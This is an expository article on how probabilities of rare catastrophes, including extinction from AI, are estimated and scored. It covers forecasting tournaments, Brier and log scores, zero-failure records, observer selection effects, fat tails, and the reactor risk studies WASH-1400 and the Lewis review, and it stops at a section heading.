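# Estimating the probability of catastrophe: the record of experts and the prospects of AI forecasters

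## What a probability of catastrophe means and how forecasts are scored

Estimating the probability of catastrophe means assigning a number to the chance of a disaster that is rare or has never happened, such as a reactor meltdown, a pandemic from an engineered virus, or human extinction. Safety engineers, insurers, governments and research institutes produce these estimates because the case for spending money on prevention depends partly on how likely the disaster is. Artificial intelligence is now among the most disputed subjects. Researchers call a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in existential disaster "P(doom)", and these estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

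People often treat two questions about these numbers as one: how accurate expert estimates have been where anyone could check them, and whether a highly capable AI system could give better ones. Answering the first does not settle the second. If experts did badly because they reasoned badly, a better reasoner should do better. But if the evidence they needed does not exist, a better reasoner may gain little, and it might be impossible to detect any improvement. Both questions also require some agreement about what the numbers mean and what would make one better than another.

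### Thresholds and dates

A catastrophe is an event above a stated threshold of harm, and the threshold varies between studies. In the 2022 tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, an event counted as a catastrophe if more than 10% of all humans died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Some participants were superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, report the superforecasters' median probabilities for AI risks. These were 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100 for a catastrophe caused by AI, and 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100 for extinction caused by AI. The largest of these four figures from the same group is about 21,000 times the smallest.

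Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, uses a different threshold. It defines "near extinction" as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. A 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports that in September 2023 the site's forecasts for AI were 6.16% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 3.39% for near extinction.

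"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without people dying out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future and any way of regaining it, possibly while living in comfort. Other researchers use the term more narrowly. In a 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

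The same disaster can be classified differently under these definitions. Suppose an AI-made plague kills all but 100 million people within five years, and the survivors rebuild over the following centuries. This is a catastrophe but not extinction under the 2022 tournament's definitions, and near extinction under Metaculus's. It is not an existential catastrophe under the 2023 definition, because humanity recovers. Comfortable but permanent disempowerment meets Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, but none of the definitions based on population or economic output.

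In the 2023 study, the choice of question also affected how much people seemed to disagree. The sceptical group's median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. When the researchers asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. The two questions differ in both the harms they count and the period they cover, so the comparison cannot show which difference did more to narrow the gap.

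People citing a forecast can easily lose these details. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Ord for a probability of about one in six of human extinction by 2100, but Hadshar notes that his figure was for existential catastrophe by 2120. The date matters because humanity will end eventually, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* when she argues against equating existential catastrophe with extinction. The probability of extinction with no date attached is therefore close to 100%, whatever one thinks of AI. P(doom) has other problems besides a missing date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people mean different outcomes by "doom" and have no standard method for estimating its probability.

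### Frequency and degree of belief

On one interpretation, a probability is a long-run frequency. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States at 1 in 8 million and in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. One can calculate such figures by dividing annual deaths by the population. An event's base rate is the share of past cases in which it occurred.

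Human extinction can happen only once, so its probability can't be calculated from how often it has happened. Most forecasters instead treat the probability as a degree of belief. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* explains this with a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. The result is fixed, so "50% heads" describes the speaker's ignorance, and it means that the speaker would accept an even bet. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a degree of belief can also be explained by comparison with a lottery. A person who gives an event a 10% probability considers it exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten.

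Some philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that unique events can have probabilities. The usual reply is that every event is unique if described fully, and that a frequency can be calculated only after someone decides which events belong together, a decision that can change the answer a good deal. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the American claim, before the invasion of 2003, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Of 194 countries, 8 had or probably had nuclear weapons, a base rate of 4%. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises it to 13%, and counting only the Middle East gives 17%. All three are far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence reports, and a commission later found that the weapons did not exist. But none of the three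 is based on anything particular to Iraq, such as its use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. Hájek (2023) writes, in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, that the right class for comparison depends on all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear how to decide what is relevant without already using probabilities.

A degree of belief is still not arbitrary, and it has to be consistent with the person's other degrees of belief. For example, extinction cannot be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it, or more likely by 2030 than by 2100. A single outcome almost never refutes a single forecast, since an event given a 10% chance may well happen, but anyone can take one person's forecasts of many unrelated, unique events and count how many of the events happened.

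Numbers are also harder to misread than words. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought that the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The report's author later said that they had meant "not too good". Mellers and colleagues repeat an account in which Kennedy took the phrase to mean something better.

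### Calibration, discrimination and two scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happen. A forecaster discriminates well by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Neither implies the other. In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of them; she says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. A third says 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one. He discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, though anyone who had noticed the pattern could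 correct his forecasts.

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.21 and the second forecaster scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from discrimination.

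The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, again averaged over the questions. It is zero for a perfect forecaster and negative for everyone else. The table applies both scores to four invented forecasts, using natural logarithms.

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 90% | happened | 0.010 | −0.11 |
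| The mayor wins re-election | 70% | happened | 0.090 | −0.36 |
| A rail strike ends this week | 20% | did not happen | 0.040 | −0.22 |
| The central bank cuts rates this month | 5% | happened | 0.903 | −3.00 |
| **Average** | | | **0.261** | **−0.92** |

Someone who had answered 50% to everything would have scored slightly better, with 0.25 and −0.69, because the single confident miss outweighs the three good forecasts. If the forecaster had given the rate cut 0.1% instead of 5%, the average Brier score would have risen only from 0.261 to 0.285, because no squared difference can exceed 1. The average log score would have roughly doubled, from −0.92 to −1.90, and with a stated probability of zero it would have been minus infinity. The choice between the two scores seldom matters much for ordinary questions, but it matters a great deal for very small probabilities. Distinguishing good estimates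 of such probabilities from bad ones takes an enormous number of cases with either score.

Under both scores, a forecaster expects to score best by stating the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability p and states q, her expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p.

Published Brier scores use two scales. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, the event and its absence, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those on the scale used above. Chang and colleagues use the original. Mellers and colleagues print the original formula, but the results of their worked example, 0.16 and 0.36, fit the halved version. Readers comparing scores across papers therefore have to check which scale each paper uses.

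### Where estimates come from, and the record on short-range questions

The simplest way to estimate a probability is from past frequency, as with floods. When there are too few past accidents to count, engineers build a risk model by listing the steps that lead to a failure, giving each step a probability and combining them. Experts can estimate the whole probability or fill the gaps in such a model, sometimes through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probability judgements from several experts. Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask many people the same questions and score their answers. Researchers have recently added AI forecasters, language models that output probabilities for future events, usually using search tools and a fixed research procedure. These methods overlap, since a risk model of something that has never happened consists largely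 of expert judgements about the individual steps.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on political and economic affairs and comparing them with what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who applied one large theory to everything.

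Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran tournaments in which five university teams forecast world events. They answered 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won every year by a wide margin. At the end of each year it moved the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams, and these were the first superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues report that their accuracy stayed high across hundreds of questions, year after year, whereas it should have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Less talented forecasters could also improve. Chang and colleagues found that randomly assigned training of under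 an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

The project's best method of combining forecasts gave extra weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 100% when the data supported it. Its forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. Superforecasters' accuracy fell when the researchers rounded their answers to the nearest ten percentage points, so their finer distinctions carried information. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The same rounding would turn both into zero. The questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation mostly resolved within a year, and Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, long horizons or unprecedented events.

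Weather forecasters work under much easier conditions. The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of precipitation nationwide since 1965, with precipitation defined as at least 0.01 inch in a specified period. Murphy and Winkler (1973) ran three experiments on such judgements in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from experimental and everyday forecasts that weather forecasters can state probabilities reliably, which is the meteorologist's term for being well calibrated. A forecaster who says 30% learns within a day or so whether it rained, and after a few months can look back over dozens of such days. Feedback is probably not the only reason for their good calibration, since meteorologists also have physical models and long records,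 but Chang and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which feedback improved both calibration and discrimination.

Forecasters can also learn from feedback on past cases. Geologists at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell once gave some drilling sites a 40% chance of producing oil, but fewer than 20% of those sites did. The company then gave the geologists old cases with the results removed, asked for probabilities, and told them what the drillers had found. Afterwards, about 30% of the sites they rated at 30% produced oil. This method requires an archive of similar cases with known outcomes.

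## Why forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check

Someone estimating the chance of a one-in-a-thousand disaster usually has neither the quick feedback of a weather forecaster nor an archive like Shell's. As a result, the scores that work well for rain forecasts can barely distinguish a good forecast from one that is ten times too high.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose the true chance of some accident is 0.1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 1%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question on average. Someone who says 70% when the true chance is 60% scores 0.01 worse on average, more than a hundred times as much, though most people would consider this the smaller error.

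The log score does better. On a question where no accident happens, the first forecaster scores ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.00905, more than the second. When an accident happens, he scores ln 10, or about 2.30, less. His average gain is therefore 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.30, or about 0.0067 nats per question (a nat is the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms). His total gain over many questions is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes were under his forecasts than under the second forecaster's. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 445 independent questions at this rate.

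Even then the test can mislead. With 445 questions, there is a 64% chance of no accidents, in which case the evidence favours the better forecaster by 56 to 1. There is a 29% chance of exactly one accident, which cuts the evidence to less than 6 to 1. In the remaining 7% of cases, two or more accidents happen and the evidence favours the forecaster whose probability was off by a factor of ten. The four years of American intelligence tournaments that Mellers and colleagues describe covered just over 500 events. A tournament of that size would be just about large enough for this single comparison if every question were about a one-in-a-thousand event.

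The same arithmetic applies to extinction from AI by 2100, which superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put at 0.38% and domain experts at 3%. If the superforecasters are right, it would take about 160 independent questions of this kind for the evidence to favor their forecast over the experts' by 20 to 1, but there is only one, and it resolves in 2100.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the log score for forecasting tournaments on rare disasters. They oppose some scholars' proposal to go further and penalize underestimates more than overestimates, because it would give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Policymakers can instead account for the greater harm of an underestimate when they decide what to do.

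### Records with no disasters in them

Often the disaster has never happened, so the only record is a run of years without one. In such cases statisticians use the "rule of three": if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. If the probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be less than 5%. A machine that has run for 100 years without a disaster may still have an annual risk of 3%, though the same record is also compatible with a risk of zero. It would take about three million years without a disaster to support a claim that the annual risk is less than one in a million.

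Both calculations assume independent trials, which are rare for catastrophes. If a thousand towns escape a pandemic in the same year, that counts as roughly one trial, not a thousand, because the same pandemic could reach many of them. Even weak correlations between questions make their average outcome much more uncertain. If every pair among 445 questions has a correlation of 0.1, the average is as uncertain as that of about ten independent questions.

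Conditions also change from one trial to the next. People redesign equipment after an accident or a near miss, so later years are no longer trials of the original risk. Similarly, a year without a disaster from the language models of 2022 is weak evidence about the safety of much more capable ones. Nuclear reactors come closer than most technologies to providing repeated trials, since many similar reactors have run for decades, but they share designs, suppliers and regulators, so the trials are not fully independent.

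### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Without a useful record, scientists may calculate a risk from theory, and the results can be far smaller than any experience could confirm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after finding a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer is that the report has given the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that the reader needs is

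P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

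The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which implies that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

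A forecast can be wrong because of an error in the background theory, the model built from it or the calculation. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory he used did not include radioactive heating, which physicists had not yet discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A calculation error led to the loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

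The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and the stars have survived. One influential analysis used this argument, in about 30 steps, to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

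The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected upper bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The corrected argument still indicated that the collider was safe, but nobody could have known it would until the flaw was noticed.

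A later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, was better protected against mistakes because each of its arguments covered some of the cases in which the previous one failed. They first argued that any black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done harm. If both arguments were wrong, fast-growing black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The written analysis gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The chance of an error in the physics is so much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ that readers can learn almost nothing about the risk from this figure.

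Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. This reasoning doesn't rule out every action. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world through some unknown mechanism, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel. The paper also applies the formula to its own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

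The result then depends on P(X | not A), and the example's value for it is less secure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use. If the argument is flawed, the reader is left with whatever probability seemed reasonable without it, which can also be tiny. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery in which Bob's ticket has a minute chance of winning. The draw might be rigged, but nobody has more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so that possibility doesn't change his chance.

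Adding the one-in-a-million correction makes no practical difference to most estimates of AI risk, such as 2% or 3%. But it would double the superforecasters' 0.0001% estimate for extinction from AI by 2030, unless they had already allowed for their own mistakes.

### Records that only survivors can read

Tegmark and Bostrom noticed an observer selection effect, which arises because only a species that has survived can examine its own record. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so by the rule of three the risk of natural extinction is below about one in 100,000 per year. But if the true risk were much higher and most intelligent species died out early, the few survivors would also find no extinction in their past.

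Whether survival should count as evidence of safety is disputed. Imagine two equally plausible universes. In the safe one every inhabited planet survives, and in the dangerous one only one in a thousand does. On one view, anyone able to ask which universe they live in must be on a planet that survived, so the odds stay even. On the opposing view, survival favours the safe universe by a thousand to one. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports this second view. Many marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but it would be odd for him to conclude nothing about whether they meant to kill him.

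Defenders of the first view can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots and could have predicted his death, whereas nobody existed beforehand to predict whether the Earth would produce observers. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people should reason as if they might never have existed, and accident statistics cannot settle that question.

Some evidence partly avoids the problem. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound relies on this argument, so it depends on a model of how fast planets formed. For strangelets, the survival of distant stars is also evidence, because people on Earth could survive the destruction of another star and see it. It isn't evidence about vacuum collapse, another disaster that critics of colliders feared, because the collapse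 would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

The effect is also much weaker for catastrophes that leave survivors. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people to record it, so the absence of one from history is nearly ordinary evidence that such disasters are rare. The record is least trustworthy for extinction, which would leave no one to record it.

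### Harm with no typical size

Brier and log scores measure how well a forecast predicted whether an event would happen, but for many disasters the size of the event matters more. Nassim Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. His bet makes sense because a fall, though less likely, could be enormous. He could have an excellent record of predicting whether the market will rise and still lose all his money if he bet on a rise.

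The size of this gap depends on how quickly large outcomes become rare in the tail of the distribution. Human height has a thin tail, so people who pass a high threshold usually pass it only slightly. The death tolls of wars have a fat tail, and a war that passes a high threshold may exceed it many times over. In the standard fat-tailed model, the probability of a harm greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and harms above a high threshold average α/(α − 1) times the threshold. If α is 2, disasters that kill at least a million people kill two million on average. If α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration, the average is 7.7 million, and if α is 1.05, it is 21 million. Two forecasters could therefore give the same probability of a disaster above the threshold, and earn the same Brier score, while expecting very different numbers of deaths.

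*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that fattening the tails of a distribution makes an outcome more than one standard deviation from the average less likely, but increases its consequences. Someone who follows only the probability would conclude that the danger had fallen.

One reply is that forecasters can give probabilities for several thresholds instead of one, or estimate the death tolls that have a 25%, 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded. Karger and colleagues recommend a method like this. Taleb notes that exactly matching an open-ended harm would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets, but a handful is much better than one. The objection is also weaker for the largest catastrophes. If a catastrophe is defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity, the toll can be at most ten times the threshold, and no toll can exceed extinction.

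Philip Tetlock and Taleb began a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it, partly because Taleb preferred to make institutions robust to shocks rather than estimate how likely the shocks are. Tetlock's more practical reply, which Karger and colleagues set out, is that protecting against every extreme event would be extremely expensive, so someone has to set priorities, which requires probabilities. That seems right, but it doesn't make the probabilities any easier to obtain, and neither does using a full distribution of harm. Suppose researchers estimate α at 1.15 from 30 past disasters. The usual standard error is about 0.21, so values from 0.94 to 1.36 are plausible. The average disaster is less than four times the threshold if α is 1.36, but the formula has no finite average if α is 0.94.

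### How people handle tiny probabilities

Forecasters lack data, and people are also bad at estimating very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues, summarising decades of psychological research, report that people usually ignore very unlikely events but overweight them once a question draws attention to them. Asking someone for the probability of extinction may therefore raise their estimate. Taleb accepts that people overweight small probabilities in experiments with stated odds and fixed prizes, but he doubts that they do so with real dangers. A person who overestimates deaths from botulism or floods may be allowing for how bad such events can get.

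The format of the question can matter even more. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, 912 American college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers later asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than the median given in percentages, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

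Part of the fall may come from the examples, several of which were very improbable, rather than from the odds format, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. People who think in percentages may also treat 1% as the smallest natural answer. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters and domain experts, who have more practice with probabilities and many of whom had firm views beforehand, but the follow-up included only the public. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

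Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, asks whether even good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Some advocates of precaution argue that if they can't, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Real events are of little use for testing this ability, because if the smaller figure is correct, it would take about 300,000 independent questions to favor it over the larger by 20 to 1.

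The institute therefore planned to check whether forecasters' answers are consistent with one another, to ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as lightning, and to test them in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities and can generate as many disasters as they need. Karger and colleagues also propose using simulations for training, including practice in distinguishing systems that correct themselves from those that can run out of control. Doing well in a simulation is good evidence that a person can work with small probabilities, but much weaker evidence that the person knows which simulation resembles the real world.

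### Testing the tail where data exist

For heavy rain, floods and other hazards with long records, statisticians can test forecasts of extremes more directly, but even there an average score is not enough. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof that no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A forecast that is wrong only about the most extreme outcomes can have an average score arbitrarily close to perfect, because those outcomes are so rare. Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes does not remove the problem.

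They propose two checks on outcomes above a high threshold. Suppose that rain forecasts for many towns and days imply a total of 200 days with more than 50 millimetres. The first check is whether about 200 such days occurred. The second is whether, on the days that did pass 50 millimetres, the rain exceeded it by as much as the forecasts implied. For example, about a tenth of the actual amounts should fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution above 50 millimetres.

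A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. One who predicts three times too many extreme days may still describe their severity correctly. Another may predict the right number of extreme days but expect them on the wrong dates, so the actual storms will be far heavier than she forecast for those days.

Allen and colleagues applied their checks to European rainfall forecasts. The checks show whether a forecast's tail is too light or too heavy, but when the paper appeared there were no methods for correcting the tail. They also require a fair number of outcomes above the threshold, so nobody can apply them directly to a disaster that has never happened. Ord and colleagues suggest testing the same risk model on smaller and more common disasters. This is reasonable for earthquakes if large ones arise in much the same way as small ones, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe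 that would arise differently from any smaller accident on record.

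## Reactor and Space Shuttle risk estimates compared with experience

Nuclear power reactors and the Space Shuttle are among the few machines for which people calculated the risk of a rare accident before one happened. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), and the Shuttle flew 135 times. These records are too short to confirm a risk of one in a million, but they can show that an estimate was badly wrong.

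### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and both run on the same power supply. The failure at the top of the tree is "no emergency cooling", which happens if both pumps break down or if the power fails. Engineers draw an "and" gate where all the causes must occur together and an "or" gate where any one is enough. They can also trace each cause further back. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, gives a faulty control switch and a valve that does not open as possible causes of a pump failure.

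Suppose each of two pumps breaks down on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the reactor needs it, and the power fails on 1 in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, both pumps break down on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of occasions, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the power failures gives 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, or about 1 in 900.

A power supply failure is a common cause, meaning a single fault that disables several parts at once. An analyst who overlooked it might see in the maintenance records that each pump fails to run on about 1.1% of occasions, counting all causes. If she squared that figure to estimate the risk that both pumps fail, she would get about 1 in 8,300, which is nine times too low. Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent, and a power failure stops both pumps. If the owners added a third pump on the same supply, her estimate would fall to about 1 in 750,000,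 while the true risk would stay at about 1 in 1,000.

An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the fault tree gives a probability of about 1.1 in 1,000 that the emergency cooling then fails. The fuel would melt about 1.1 times in a million reactor-years. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, a large release of radioactivity follows about once in nine million reactor-years.

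The estimate that the containment fails one time in ten could also be too low. About 91% of the melts in the example begin with a power failure. If the water sprays that protect the containment need the same power, they will be out of action in nearly all of those cases, and the containment may fail much more often.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The first American estimate of reactor risk came from the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 opinion poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the experts estimated a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year for an accident in which the normal cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment all failed. The commission admitted, however, that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

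In 1972 the commission began a study to calculate the risk instead, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sixty people worked on it for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety in 1975, published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400. The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the team expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. The team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, so the core melt estimate ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

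American commercial reactors of this type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the risk was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The calculated risk was 300 times lower, and only the fault trees and event trees supported a figure that low.

Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, because the containment would hold back most of the radioactivity. The team calculated that accidents at 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team expected about 170 extra cancers a year, with most of the cancers occurring over a few decades.

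After critics attacked the calculations, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its stated uncertainty was too small, but could not say by how much. Some errors made the risk look too large, such as giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry in Alabama had done when a fire disabled safety equipment in 1975. Other errors, such as a weak treatment of failures with a common cause, probably made it look too small.

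The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. An automatic cut-off for certain pumps made one type of core melt ten times less likely in the plant studied, but many of the other reactors had no such cut-off.

The group's clearest example of a bad calculation concerned control rods, which slide into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. The team's lower bound, one in a trillion, assumed that the rods failed independently. Its upper bound, one in a million, assumed that in 1% of cases where one rod failed, all three did. The team then took the geometric mean of the two bounds (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion.

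Lewis and colleagues found no good reason for this choice. The lower bound was absurdly low, because rods in the same reactor share designs, makers and maintenance crews. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher than the geometric mean. The lower bound barely affects the ordinary average but reduces the geometric mean a thousandfold.

Operating experience later provided a rough check on the estimate for the whole shutdown system. During a test in Germany, staff found the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the team's estimate. The figure is weak evidence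 because it is based on a single failure, but it didn't depend on an arbitrary average.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, defended the core-melt figure. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the true risk could be at most four times higher and was probably much lower. Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to use fault trees and event trees more widely, mainly to find the most important weaknesses. One committee member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

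The NRC accepted the review's findings. According to the NRC's own history, Rasmussen's team had presented its very low probabilities with more confidence than its limited data justified.

### Expert panels in the 1990 study

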